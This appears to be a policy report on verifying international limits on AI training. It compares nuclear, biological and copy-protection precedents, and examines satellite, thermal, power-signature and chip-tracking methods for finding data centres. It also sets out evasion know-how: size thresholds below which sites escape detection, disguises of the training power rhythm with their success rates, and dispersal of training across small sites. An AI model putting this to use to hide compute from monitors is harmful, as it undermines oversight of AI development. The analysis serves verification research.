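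Long-range missiles in silos are an easy case. A silo is large, stays in one place and looks different from a civilian launch pad, and long-range rockets have few other uses. Biotechnology is a hard case. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it may be in a factory full of trade secrets. Nuclear technology is in between. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or car industry. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states accepted nuclear inspections.

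Their evidence includes a failed 1964 attempt to freeze missile numbers and the American-Soviet agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later success. Vaynman and Volpe stress that missiles and civilian space rockets had come to look different, as missiles moved into silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads. Satellites improved in the same years that the rockets came to look different, so it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

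Biological weapons show that detection can fail as badly as copy protection. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, then ran a large secret programme for nearly two decades. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and nobody outside could prove otherwise. Iraq concealed most of its biological programme from inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The convention still has no standing body of inspectors, which Daley attributes partly to disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls.

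Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be one of the hardest cases, because it will look like civilian AI and both will be widespread. Daley places large training clusters nearer the middle in difficulty. They are big industrial sites that use a lot of power, but one cluster may do commercial work, intelligence analysis and military research in the same month.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would have to announce every training run above a certain size and let monitors follow it. He assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises and that neither expects a small lead to become permanent. Even then, he argues, the familiar problems of verification could aggravate each other:

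1. A country fears that monitors will learn its secrets, so it limits the data they receive.
2. With less data, the monitors are less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. A higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

Better analysis can speed up this loop. Software that finds an unannounced training run can also reveal from the same records how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, especially if analysts combine the records with satellite images and job advertisements. A rival can also store the records and study them later with better AI, so a government has to judge the danger of disclosure by what the rival may be able to infer in ten years.

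This point about stored data is the strongest part of the argument because it holds even if inspectors behave properly. Each step also has a precedent. Khrushchev and Saddam Hussein restricted access because they feared spies, and in the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, opponents sustained a technical doubt for years.

But Daley gives no case in which the whole loop occurred, and the negotiations of 1960 to 1963 did not follow it. The American demand fell from 20 inspections to seven in that period, partly because seismology improved. The talks failed, but not because the standard of proof kept rising. Better analysis raises both the chance of catching a cheat and how much each disclosure reveals. It makes agreement harder only if the second effect outweighs the first, which Daley assumes without measuring either. Satellites made agreement easier in 1972 by making inspections unnecessary,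 and the factory sensor of 1987 also made agreement easier.

Daley wants monitoring to work more like that sensor. His "filterability" requirement is that a monitoring channel should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods would work against a determined state. Daley also recommends joint technical trials like those of the Group of Scientific Experts, but on a much shorter schedule.

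The nuclear record gives some reason for optimism. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that worries about secrecy were manageable. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Verification also tended to grow stronger over time. Early inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, but after Iraq nearly built a bomb in spite of inspections, governments gave inspectors greater powers and more access. Baker's conclusion for AI depends on methods of checking chips without exposing their users' data, which engineers had not yet developed. His later study with Kulp was more doubtful about checks built into the chips themselves.

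### Eight cases compared

The table sets the historical cases side by side. The last three are restrictions that partly worked.

| Case | Goal | Who holds the instrument | Whose cooperation it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground nuclear tests | Notice each test | Observers outside the country | Almost nobody's for large tests | Observers detected all six North Korean tests |
| Missiles in silos | Count them | The rival, with satellites | Almost nobody's | The superpowers agreed on limits in 1972 |
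| Biological weapons | Notice a secret programme | Inspectors, if the suspect admits them | The suspect's | Iraq and the Soviet Union hid programmes for years |
| Clipper chip | Keep police access to calls | The caller | Every caller's, including criminals' | Few people bought it |
| DVD players | Prevent every copy | The owner | Every owner's | One break exposed nearly all discs |
| Game consoles | Limit copying while games sell | The owner, but the maker runs the online service | Most owners' | Some owners copy games, most buy them |
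| Film streaming | Keep most viewers paying | The viewer, but the company runs the servers | Most viewers' | Films leak, but most viewers pay |
| Banknote detection in copiers | Stop casual counterfeiting | The owner | Manufacturers' and most owners' | It stops casual copying but not professionals |

Console makers have failed in many of the same ways as the designers of DVD players. In 2018 hackers published a flaw in the start-up program of the Nvidia processor in Nintendo's Switch. Nintendo could correct it in new consoles but not in the millions it had already sold. However, each owner had to modify their own machine, and Nintendo could ban modified consoles from its online service. Pirates soon post copies of popular streaming series, but streaming companies can similarly close accounts and, as Biddle and colleagues had advised, compete on convenience.

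Copiers are the most surprising success, because the owner has the whole machine and no company server checks it. Many colour copiers detect a pattern of small rings printed on banknotes and will not copy anything that has it. A skilled person could get round this check, but most owners don't want to copy money. Those who do must still print each note and persuade someone to take it, so one skilled counterfeiter can't supply the world by sharing a file. Central banks also never expected the check to stop professionals with printing presses.

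The choice of goal fits the outcomes in most of these rows. The two restrictions that had to work against nearly everyone failed, and the three with more modest aims partly succeeded. The choice of goal does not fit the outcome for biological weapons, where observers wanted only to notice a programme and still missed it. An explanation based on who holds the instrument also fits most rows, but it wrongly predicts that banknote detection would fail.

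The variable that best fits the outcomes is whether success depends on the cooperation of people who have a strong reason to refuse. North Korea could not withhold its seismic waves, and the Soviet Union could not easily hide its silos from satellites. Saddam Hussein could keep inspectors out of his palaces, criminals could avoid Clipper, and the programmers who wrote DeCSS could reverse-engineer a player program. Most copier owners have no such reason to refuse. Eight cases chosen with their results already known cannot prove a rule, and this variable overlaps with the others, since an observer who holds the instrument usually needs less cooperation. It also combines physics with politics, because physical signals determine how much cooperation an observer needs, while politics and money determine who has a reason to refuse. The need for cooperation can change within a single technology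 as the target gets smaller. A muffled nuclear test of a few hundred tonnes, unlike North Korea's largest, might require inspectors on the ground, and the tester would have a strong reason to keep them out.

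## Whether large-scale computing leaves a signal its operator cannot hide

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. A building that uses 30 megawatts for computing therefore has to get rid of about 30 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs. Its operator needs a power supply and a cooling plant of that size. If outsiders can see both without the operator's help, a large training run is hard to hide, as a large nuclear test is. The comparison holds fairly well for finding big sites, but less well for working out what the chips inside are doing.

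### How much power a training run needs

At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and one kilowatt per H100, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over 90 days, or 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, draws

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) × 1 kilowatt ≈ 32,000 kilowatts,

or 32 megawatts. This is the cluster of 32,000 chips from the earlier example. Over the 90 days it uses 69 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A slower run needs about the same energy but less power at any one time.

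| Length of the run | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 96 megawatts |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 16 megawatts |
| One year | 7,900 | 8 megawatts |

A developer willing to wait a year could manage with 8 megawatts, although competitors might have better models by then. More efficient chips would also reduce the power needed.

The figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent agrees reasonably well with Epoch AI's public database of large AI data centres. At four of the largest sites, the computing equipment has a capacity of 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent, so one kilowatt is somewhat low for a whole site.

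### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then looks for them in commercial satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

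The researchers use the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans. Then

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the power of the computing equipment alone. The overhead is greater than one because the cooling plant also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

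For most estimates, product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, partly because an image does not show how fast the fans turn. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. The researchers had adjusted the model using the same figures, however, so the match is weaker evidence of its accuracy. Researchers can also mistake one kind of equipment for another. When they treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

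Permits provide a separate check. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and their power. Six estimates from different sources put each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at between 139 and 190 megawatts. But companies change their plans after applying, and many countries publish much less.

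Thermal images can show whether a finished building is in use. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for sites whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, because their chips and cooling run constantly. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to find out when a site has started operating.

Power companies have more direct evidence, since they know how much electricity each customer uses. An analyst can search their records for a high load that barely changes between day and night.

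| Channel | What it can show | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Construction, cooling plant, generators and substations | Nobody's |
| Thermal images | Whether a site is giving off heat | Nobody's from orbit, but drones need access to the airspace |
| Permits | Planned generators, buildings and owners | Authorities that require and publish them |
| Utility records | Electricity use over time | The power company's |

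The two channels that need no cooperation show the outside of a building. A government hiding a site on its own territory could withhold the permits and utility records, and a site with its own power plant might not appear in the utility records.

### Known sites and unknown ones

Satellite images are good at exposing false statements about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a planned 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was nearing completion only around August.

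xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In spring 2025, photographs from a specially arranged flight showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outsiders detected the violation and the operator responded, but those outsiders knew where to look and what the permits allowed.

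According to the study, finding a data centre from scratch is much less promising, because even a very large one may look too generic. The study also lists cloud cover and the price of recent high-resolution images as obstacles. It proposes studying thermal satellites next. The British company SatVu launched one on 30 March 2026 that can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across.

The growth of Epoch AI's database shows how much a small group can find from mostly public sources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. A year later the database covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. On 3 December 2026 the group estimated its coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

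These figures do not measure how well the method would work against someone trying to hide, because many of the owners had announced their sites or applied for permits. The missing half is not necessarily secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It expects to miss some obscure sites, and thinks the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share of the total.

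### The ten-megawatt limit

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

Their explanation is that a smaller site uses more ordinary cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
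|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings |

Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of big towers beside a small building is suspicious, though not conclusive. The country has nearly six million commercial buildings, and 3 per cent of them would be more than 170,000, though most have smaller towers than a data centre needs. A smaller cluster of 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container.

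The figure of 10 megawatts comes from a test by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who wrote a program in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are a very small sample. A program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. A search of a whole country would also depend on how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

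They are more cautious about operators who deliberately hide their sites, and write that nobody can fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in that case, although those near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 32,000-chip cluster in the example falls within that range. Outsiders would probably notice it if its owner built it like a normal data centre, but they might miss it if the owner took precautions.

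Sales records suggest an upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, since it could not contain more chips than are missing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million. However, the largest known AI data centres contain about a million chips, so this limit rules out very little.

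The 10-megawatt limit resembles the detection limit for nuclear tests, but it may be harder to lower. Seismologists can detect smaller tests by adding stations and improving their analysis. A one-megawatt data centre may have no external feature that distinguishes it from a hotel, so a sharper photograph would not help. The limit will matter more if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, or to spread a training run across several small sites.

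### Telling training from other work

A power company that sees a constant load of 10 megawatts at a site knows only that something there runs day and night. It could be a smelter, a paper mill, a chemical plant, a chip factory or a cryptocurrency mine. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each. Cooling equipment may help distinguish a data centre from a factory, but Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats visible and infrared images as most useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites.

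An openly declared AI site is also ambiguous, since most of its chips can either train models or serve users. The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At the efficiency assumed earlier, it could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in less than three days, and counting its cooling fans would not reveal the run.

Training makes power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. In each step the chips draw high power while they calculate, then less while they exchange results. In large training runs this cycle repeats about once a second. When chips serve users, the mix of requests changes constantly, so power use usually fluctuates irregularly.

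Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter on a site's power supply could detect this rhythm. The beat changes speed when a chip overheats or a network becomes congested, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. They borrowed a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch drifts. It works as follows:

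1. Divide five minutes of readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, calculate how much each frequency stands out from the others.
3. Find the path through the pieces that follows the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump.
4. Report training if the score of the best path exceeds a threshold.

The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the recordings that contained no large run. It needed at least two readings a second, and with only one it found a third of the runs. Ordinary utility data are far too coarse. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training looks like a large and fairly steady industrial load at hourly resolution, even though the power can drop by most of its range and recover within seconds.

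Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Seven either hardly worked or slowed training a lot. The most effective made the amount of work in each step highly irregular and hid training in 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. A monitor who combined the recordings over a day still caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the rest, because their recordings looked too much like those of an innocent site.

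In an experiment, the disguise also increased the computing needed to train a small language model to the same quality by 93 per cent. If the same were true of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the operator would need about 62,000 chips instead of 32,000 to finish in 90 days. The site would then draw 62 megawatts instead of 32, making it harder to hide. It is uncertain whether the increase would be as large for a leading model, which has thousands of times as many parameters as the one tested.

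A more serious weakness is that the power readings came from a computer model. Companies keep measurements from whole data centres private, and the researchers had to design their own pattern for serving users. Some legitimate work, such as processing large batches of documents, may have a beat like that of training. Equipment that smooths the load to protect the grid could remove the beat, unless the monitor can place a meter closer to the chips. If an agreement allows small training runs, the monitor also has to determine how large a run is.

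In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A program that learned from these recordings distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was recognisable mainly by a brief dip in power while the chip updated the model's weights.

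They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. When trained on three disguises and tested on the fourth, the program recognised at least 99 per cent of the recordings for all but one disguise, and 48 to 88 per cent for that one. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised the lower rate to at least 98 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98.2 per cent accuracy using counters built into the chips, but an operator who controls the software could falsify those readings.

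Operators have more control over the signal from computing than testers have over the signal from an explosion, even though these results make workloads look about as distinguishable as explosions and earthquakes. A tester can muffle an explosion but cannot turn its outward push into the sideways slip of a fault. The rhythm of training comes from how engineers schedule the work, and they can change the schedule if they accept the drawbacks. Seismologists also had more than 2,000 nuclear tests to learn from, yet North Korea's tests still exposed a weakness in one of their rules. Nobody has yet tried these power methods on a large cluster whose operator was actually trying to hide something.

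The instruments are also in different places. Seismic waves carry evidence of an event's location and cause across borders. Satellites can locate a data centre, but a meter that takes several readings a second has to be on the site's power line, and a state can refuse to allow one. Identifying training is therefore more like the inspections that Khrushchev rejected than the seismic monitoring that detected North Korea's tests.

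### Cryptocurrency mining after the bans

Governments have already tried to find illegal computing by its heat and power use. Cryptocurrency mines are rooms or warehouses full of processors that run day and night, and several countries have banned or restricted them, often to save electricity.

China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports a sudden rise in covert mining afterwards. Researchers at the school estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then recovered to 21.1 per cent by January 2022, second only to the United States. Forkast, a news site, reported that Chinese miners were already making about 30 × 10<sup>18</sup> guesses a second in September 2021. If their machines used 50 joules per trillion guesses, a plausible average for the time, they drew about 1,500 megawatts,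 enough for more than 45 of the training clusters in the example.

The fall to zero probably never happened. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* explains that the estimates use locations reported by mining pools, services that let miners combine their efforts. Miners seem to have disguised their locations by connecting through other countries until they felt safe. The estimates therefore failed just when the ban gave miners a reason to hide where they were, but the miners still had to draw their electricity from somewhere in China.

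Bitcoin mining continued in China for years after the 2021 ban. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* ranks China third at the end of October 2025, with 14 per cent of the world's mining. It mentions cheap electricity and a boom in data centre construction in some provinces, so it is hard to tell how much of the mining the authorities failed to find and how much local officials tolerated. The Chinese case is therefore better evidence that a ban can fail than that large power loads cannot be detected.

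Malaysian authorities were clearly searching for illegal cryptocurrency mines. Between 2020 and August 2025, the national power company, Tenaga Nasional, detected 13,827 premises where miners had used electricity illegally, and it lost more than $1 billion, according to the German broadcaster DW. The average loss was about $72,000 per site. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a 10-megawatt data centre would use $72,000 worth of electricity in three days, so most of these mines must have been small or short-lived.

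The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes police drones that look for unexpected heat over shops and abandoned houses, while officers on the ground use handheld sensors to detect irregular power use. Some miners played recorded birdsong to cover the noise of their machines, but residents reported the birdsong. Detection has not ended the theft. In May 2026, a deputy energy minister put the losses at 700 million ringgit a year, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026).

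Iran shows how a government can notice the total load from cryptocurrency mining without finding the machines. In July 2025 an official of the state power company, Tavanir, estimated that mining used nearly 2,000 megawatts, about 5 per cent of the country's electricity. Iran International reports that national demand fell by 2,400 megawatts during an internet outage linked to the conflict with Israel, and that Tavanir attributed the drop to the shutdown of more than 900,000 illegal mining devices. The conflict may also have reduced other demand. Four months later, according to the Iranian news agency WANA, the head of Tehran's electricity distribution company gave lower figures of 427,000 devices and 1,400 megawatts.

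The company had found 104 illegal mines in Tehran Province. Together they drew about 3.4 megawatts, or 0.2 per cent of the lower national estimate, but the count covered only one province. The authorities still depended partly on informers. A deputy energy minister says in The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026) that they routinely offer rewards for tips. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reports in *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026) that members of parliament amended the law in December 2026 to make mining without a permit illegal.

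Mining is an unusually difficult target because the machines hardly need to communicate. An owner can put a dozen in an empty house and lose little by keeping the rest elsewhere. The average illegal mine found in Tehran Province drew 32 kilowatts, a thousandth of the power of the training cluster in the example. But the Malaysian and Iranian authorities were searching their own territory, with help from local power companies and police. A foreign monitor would be looking for a much larger site, but might have to find it with only satellites and informers.

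## Whether what stays below the detection limit matters

A cryptocurrency mine that escapes the police does little harm on its own. A government can tolerate a detection limit if the activity it misses is worth little to the people doing it. This is mostly true of nuclear tests. Whether it is also true of AI training depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs. Nobody knows the amount, and it falls as researchers find better methods.

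### What a small nuclear test can teach

In its 2012 assessment, the National Research Council described what countries could achieve with underground tests of different sizes. It distinguished countries with long testing records, especially Russia and China, from those with little or no experience.

| Yield | Chance of hiding it | Uses for a country with little experience | Further uses for an experienced country |
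|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 tonne | Good | Practice in weapons physics | Safety tests and checks on existing weapons |
| 1–100 tonnes | Depends on the location | Safety tests and work on simple designs | Low-yield weapons |
| 100 tonnes–1 kiloton | Poor, unless the tester muffles the blast | Better implosion designs | Proof of compact weapons and of some new designs |
| 1–10 kilotons | Very poor | First work on boosted weapons | Boosted weapons and some small thermonuclear ones |
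| Over 10 kilotons | None | Eventually, thermonuclear weapons | New types of strategic weapon |

A boosted weapon uses a little fusion fuel to strengthen its fission explosion, while a thermonuclear weapon uses a fission explosion to set off a separate fusion stage.

An experienced country can compare a small test with its old results and use it to check its computer models. A newcomer lacks the data, instruments and analytical methods to learn as much, and would also find it harder to conceal the test.

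Distant instruments cannot detect a properly contained test of less than a tonne. The Soviet Union carried out about 90 such experiments, and the United States carried out 46 during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 to resolve safety problems in weapons already in production. The National Research Council could not identify any significant advantage a country would gain from tests this small.

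Weapons that would threaten the United States in new ways need much larger tests than those that stay below the detection limit. Russia and China would have to set off several explosions of a few kilotons each before they could rely on strategic weapons unlike those they have already tested. A newcomer would need tests of that size to develop a modern thermonuclear weapon. The National Research Council expected monitors to detect such tests even if the tester tried to hide them.

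Its judgment concerned American security, and other countries might be less comfortable with it. Russia could threaten its neighbours with new, untested low-yield weapons based on old designs. If China did explode a device with a yield of a few hundred tonnes at Lop Nor in 2020, the test was large enough to show that a compact weapon worked. A country with no testing experience could also build a simple fission bomb without any test if it had enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Getting that material is at least as great an obstacle as a test ban, so a hidden test does not by itself give anyone an arsenal.

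### How large a site each AI threshold allows

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed international agreements that would limit training runs. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10<sup>25</sup>. The campaigner Andrea Miotti and his co-authors, and separately the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would require licences from 10<sup>25</sup> and ban runs above 10<sup>27</sup>.

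Existing laws regulate large training runs without banning them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the European Union's AI Act, which requires safety evaluations above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and California's SB 53, which above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP requires developers to report incidents and be open about risks.

The table uses the rate from the earlier example, in which 32,000 H100s complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days. The last column compares each cluster with the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, counting each chip as one H100-equivalent.

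| Threshold in FLOP | Where it appears | H100-equivalents | Power | Share of the world's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 320 | 0.32 megawatts | 0.0016 per cent |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | Ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, EU law | 3,200 | 3.2 megawatts | 0.016 per cent |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | California law | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | 0.16 per cent |
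| 10<sup>27</sup> | Bans proposed by Miotti and by Aguirre | 320,000 | 320 megawatts | 1.6 per cent |

Satellites reliably find only sites above about ten megawatts, so they would probably miss a run that broke either of the two lower limits. They could also miss a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that took a year. A treaty that slowed everyone's progress would make slow runs more attractive, because rivals would be less likely to overtake them.

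A university-led project has shown that a small site can exceed the strictest limit. In August 2026 the Marin project, which began at Stanford, started to train a model with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that a foundation run by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the computing. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run needs about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and takes some three months on eleven racks, each with 72 Nvidia processors. At the rate in the table, about 870 H100s drawing less than a megawatt could do the same work in that time. Marin publishes its progress, but someone hiding a similar run would not need a conspicuous building.

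Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they thought setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Two capable models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>), are only slightly above it. The lower the limit, the harder it is to check from outside, so they do not rely on satellites alone. They would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored data centres, and would use inspections, supply records and whistleblowers to find what satellites miss.

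### Chips without a known owner

Besides looking for hidden buildings, monitors can look for missing chips. Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, about 1.1 million of these are in China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

If further work left a million chips untraced, and all of them were in one building, they would draw a gigawatt, which would be extremely hard to hide. Power and cooling therefore limit the size of the largest hidden cluster more tightly than the number of missing chips does. For clusters small enough to hide, the number of missing chips mainly limits how many there could be, and a million would be enough for 31 clusters of 32,000.

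To rule out a secret run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by counting alone, monitors could miss no more than 1.6 per cent of the world's chips. For 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit is 0.0016 per cent. Epoch AI could not trace 22 per cent of chips, and knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI also reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so the same percentage error now leaves 2.6 times as much computing uncounted.

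Counting chips would become easier if monitors tracked each new one from the factory to a registered site. They would then have to find the hidden stock only once, when the agreement began, because its owners could not add to it.

### Training spread over many sites

A small site may also be one part of a larger cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. Each centre would draw about five megawatts, half the draw at which satellites can reliably detect a site. Together they could complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days if the distance between them did not slow the computation.

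In practice, splitting training across distant sites makes it considerably less efficient. Chips in one building exchange results after every training step, over links thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. Distant sites have to work separately for longer, then send each other compressed summaries of how their copies of the model have changed. Compression loses some information, and the copies diverge between exchanges.

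*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that about 20 participants contributed eight Nvidia B200 chips each, and likens the result to a good model of 2023 or 2024. The model scored 67 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 66 per cent for Llama 2, a model of similar size that Meta had trained in the usual way. Rahman puts the run's total computation at 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about half the strictest proposed limit.

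The company Pluralis Research used even more scattered hardware. It reports in *Agora* (2026) that 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days, at 63 per cent of the efficiency of an ordinary H100 cluster.

Volunteers are unlikely to catch up with the leading companies soon. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized training runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest ordinary ones. The decentralized runs were growing 20-fold a year and the largest ordinary runs fivefold, so at those rates catching up would take five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that volunteers could gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have completed only about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days.

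A government that spread its own chips across sites would not depend on volunteers, and it could connect the sites with fast private cables. Rahman concludes that training dispersed across sites too small for any proposed registration rule could exceed every limit in the table, and that a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost about three times as much as usual. These conclusions extrapolate well beyond any published run. But even if dispersal tripled the computation needed in the example of 20 data centres, the run would finish in about three months.

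More sites also require more purchases and staff, which makes discovery more likely. If each of 20 sites independently had a 5 per cent chance of exposure, monitors would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. A country that has to repeat its nuclear tests faces the same growing risk of discovery. However, finding one small data centre might not lead investigators to the others.

Ansari reports a broader objection from the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks governments could control it only by controlling all distributed computing. The dispersed training runs published so far are too small to support this view. Ansari expects that outsiders could lose the ability to detect leading training runs within a decade if dispersed training keeps growing.

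### Computation spent after the main training run

Developers can improve a model after its main training run, for instance by training it further on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on this later stage and used a smaller model. A rule based on total computation would have ranked the older model as the greater concern. Epoch AI expected training computation to rise again with GPT-6, so total computation may have been a poor proxy only temporarily.

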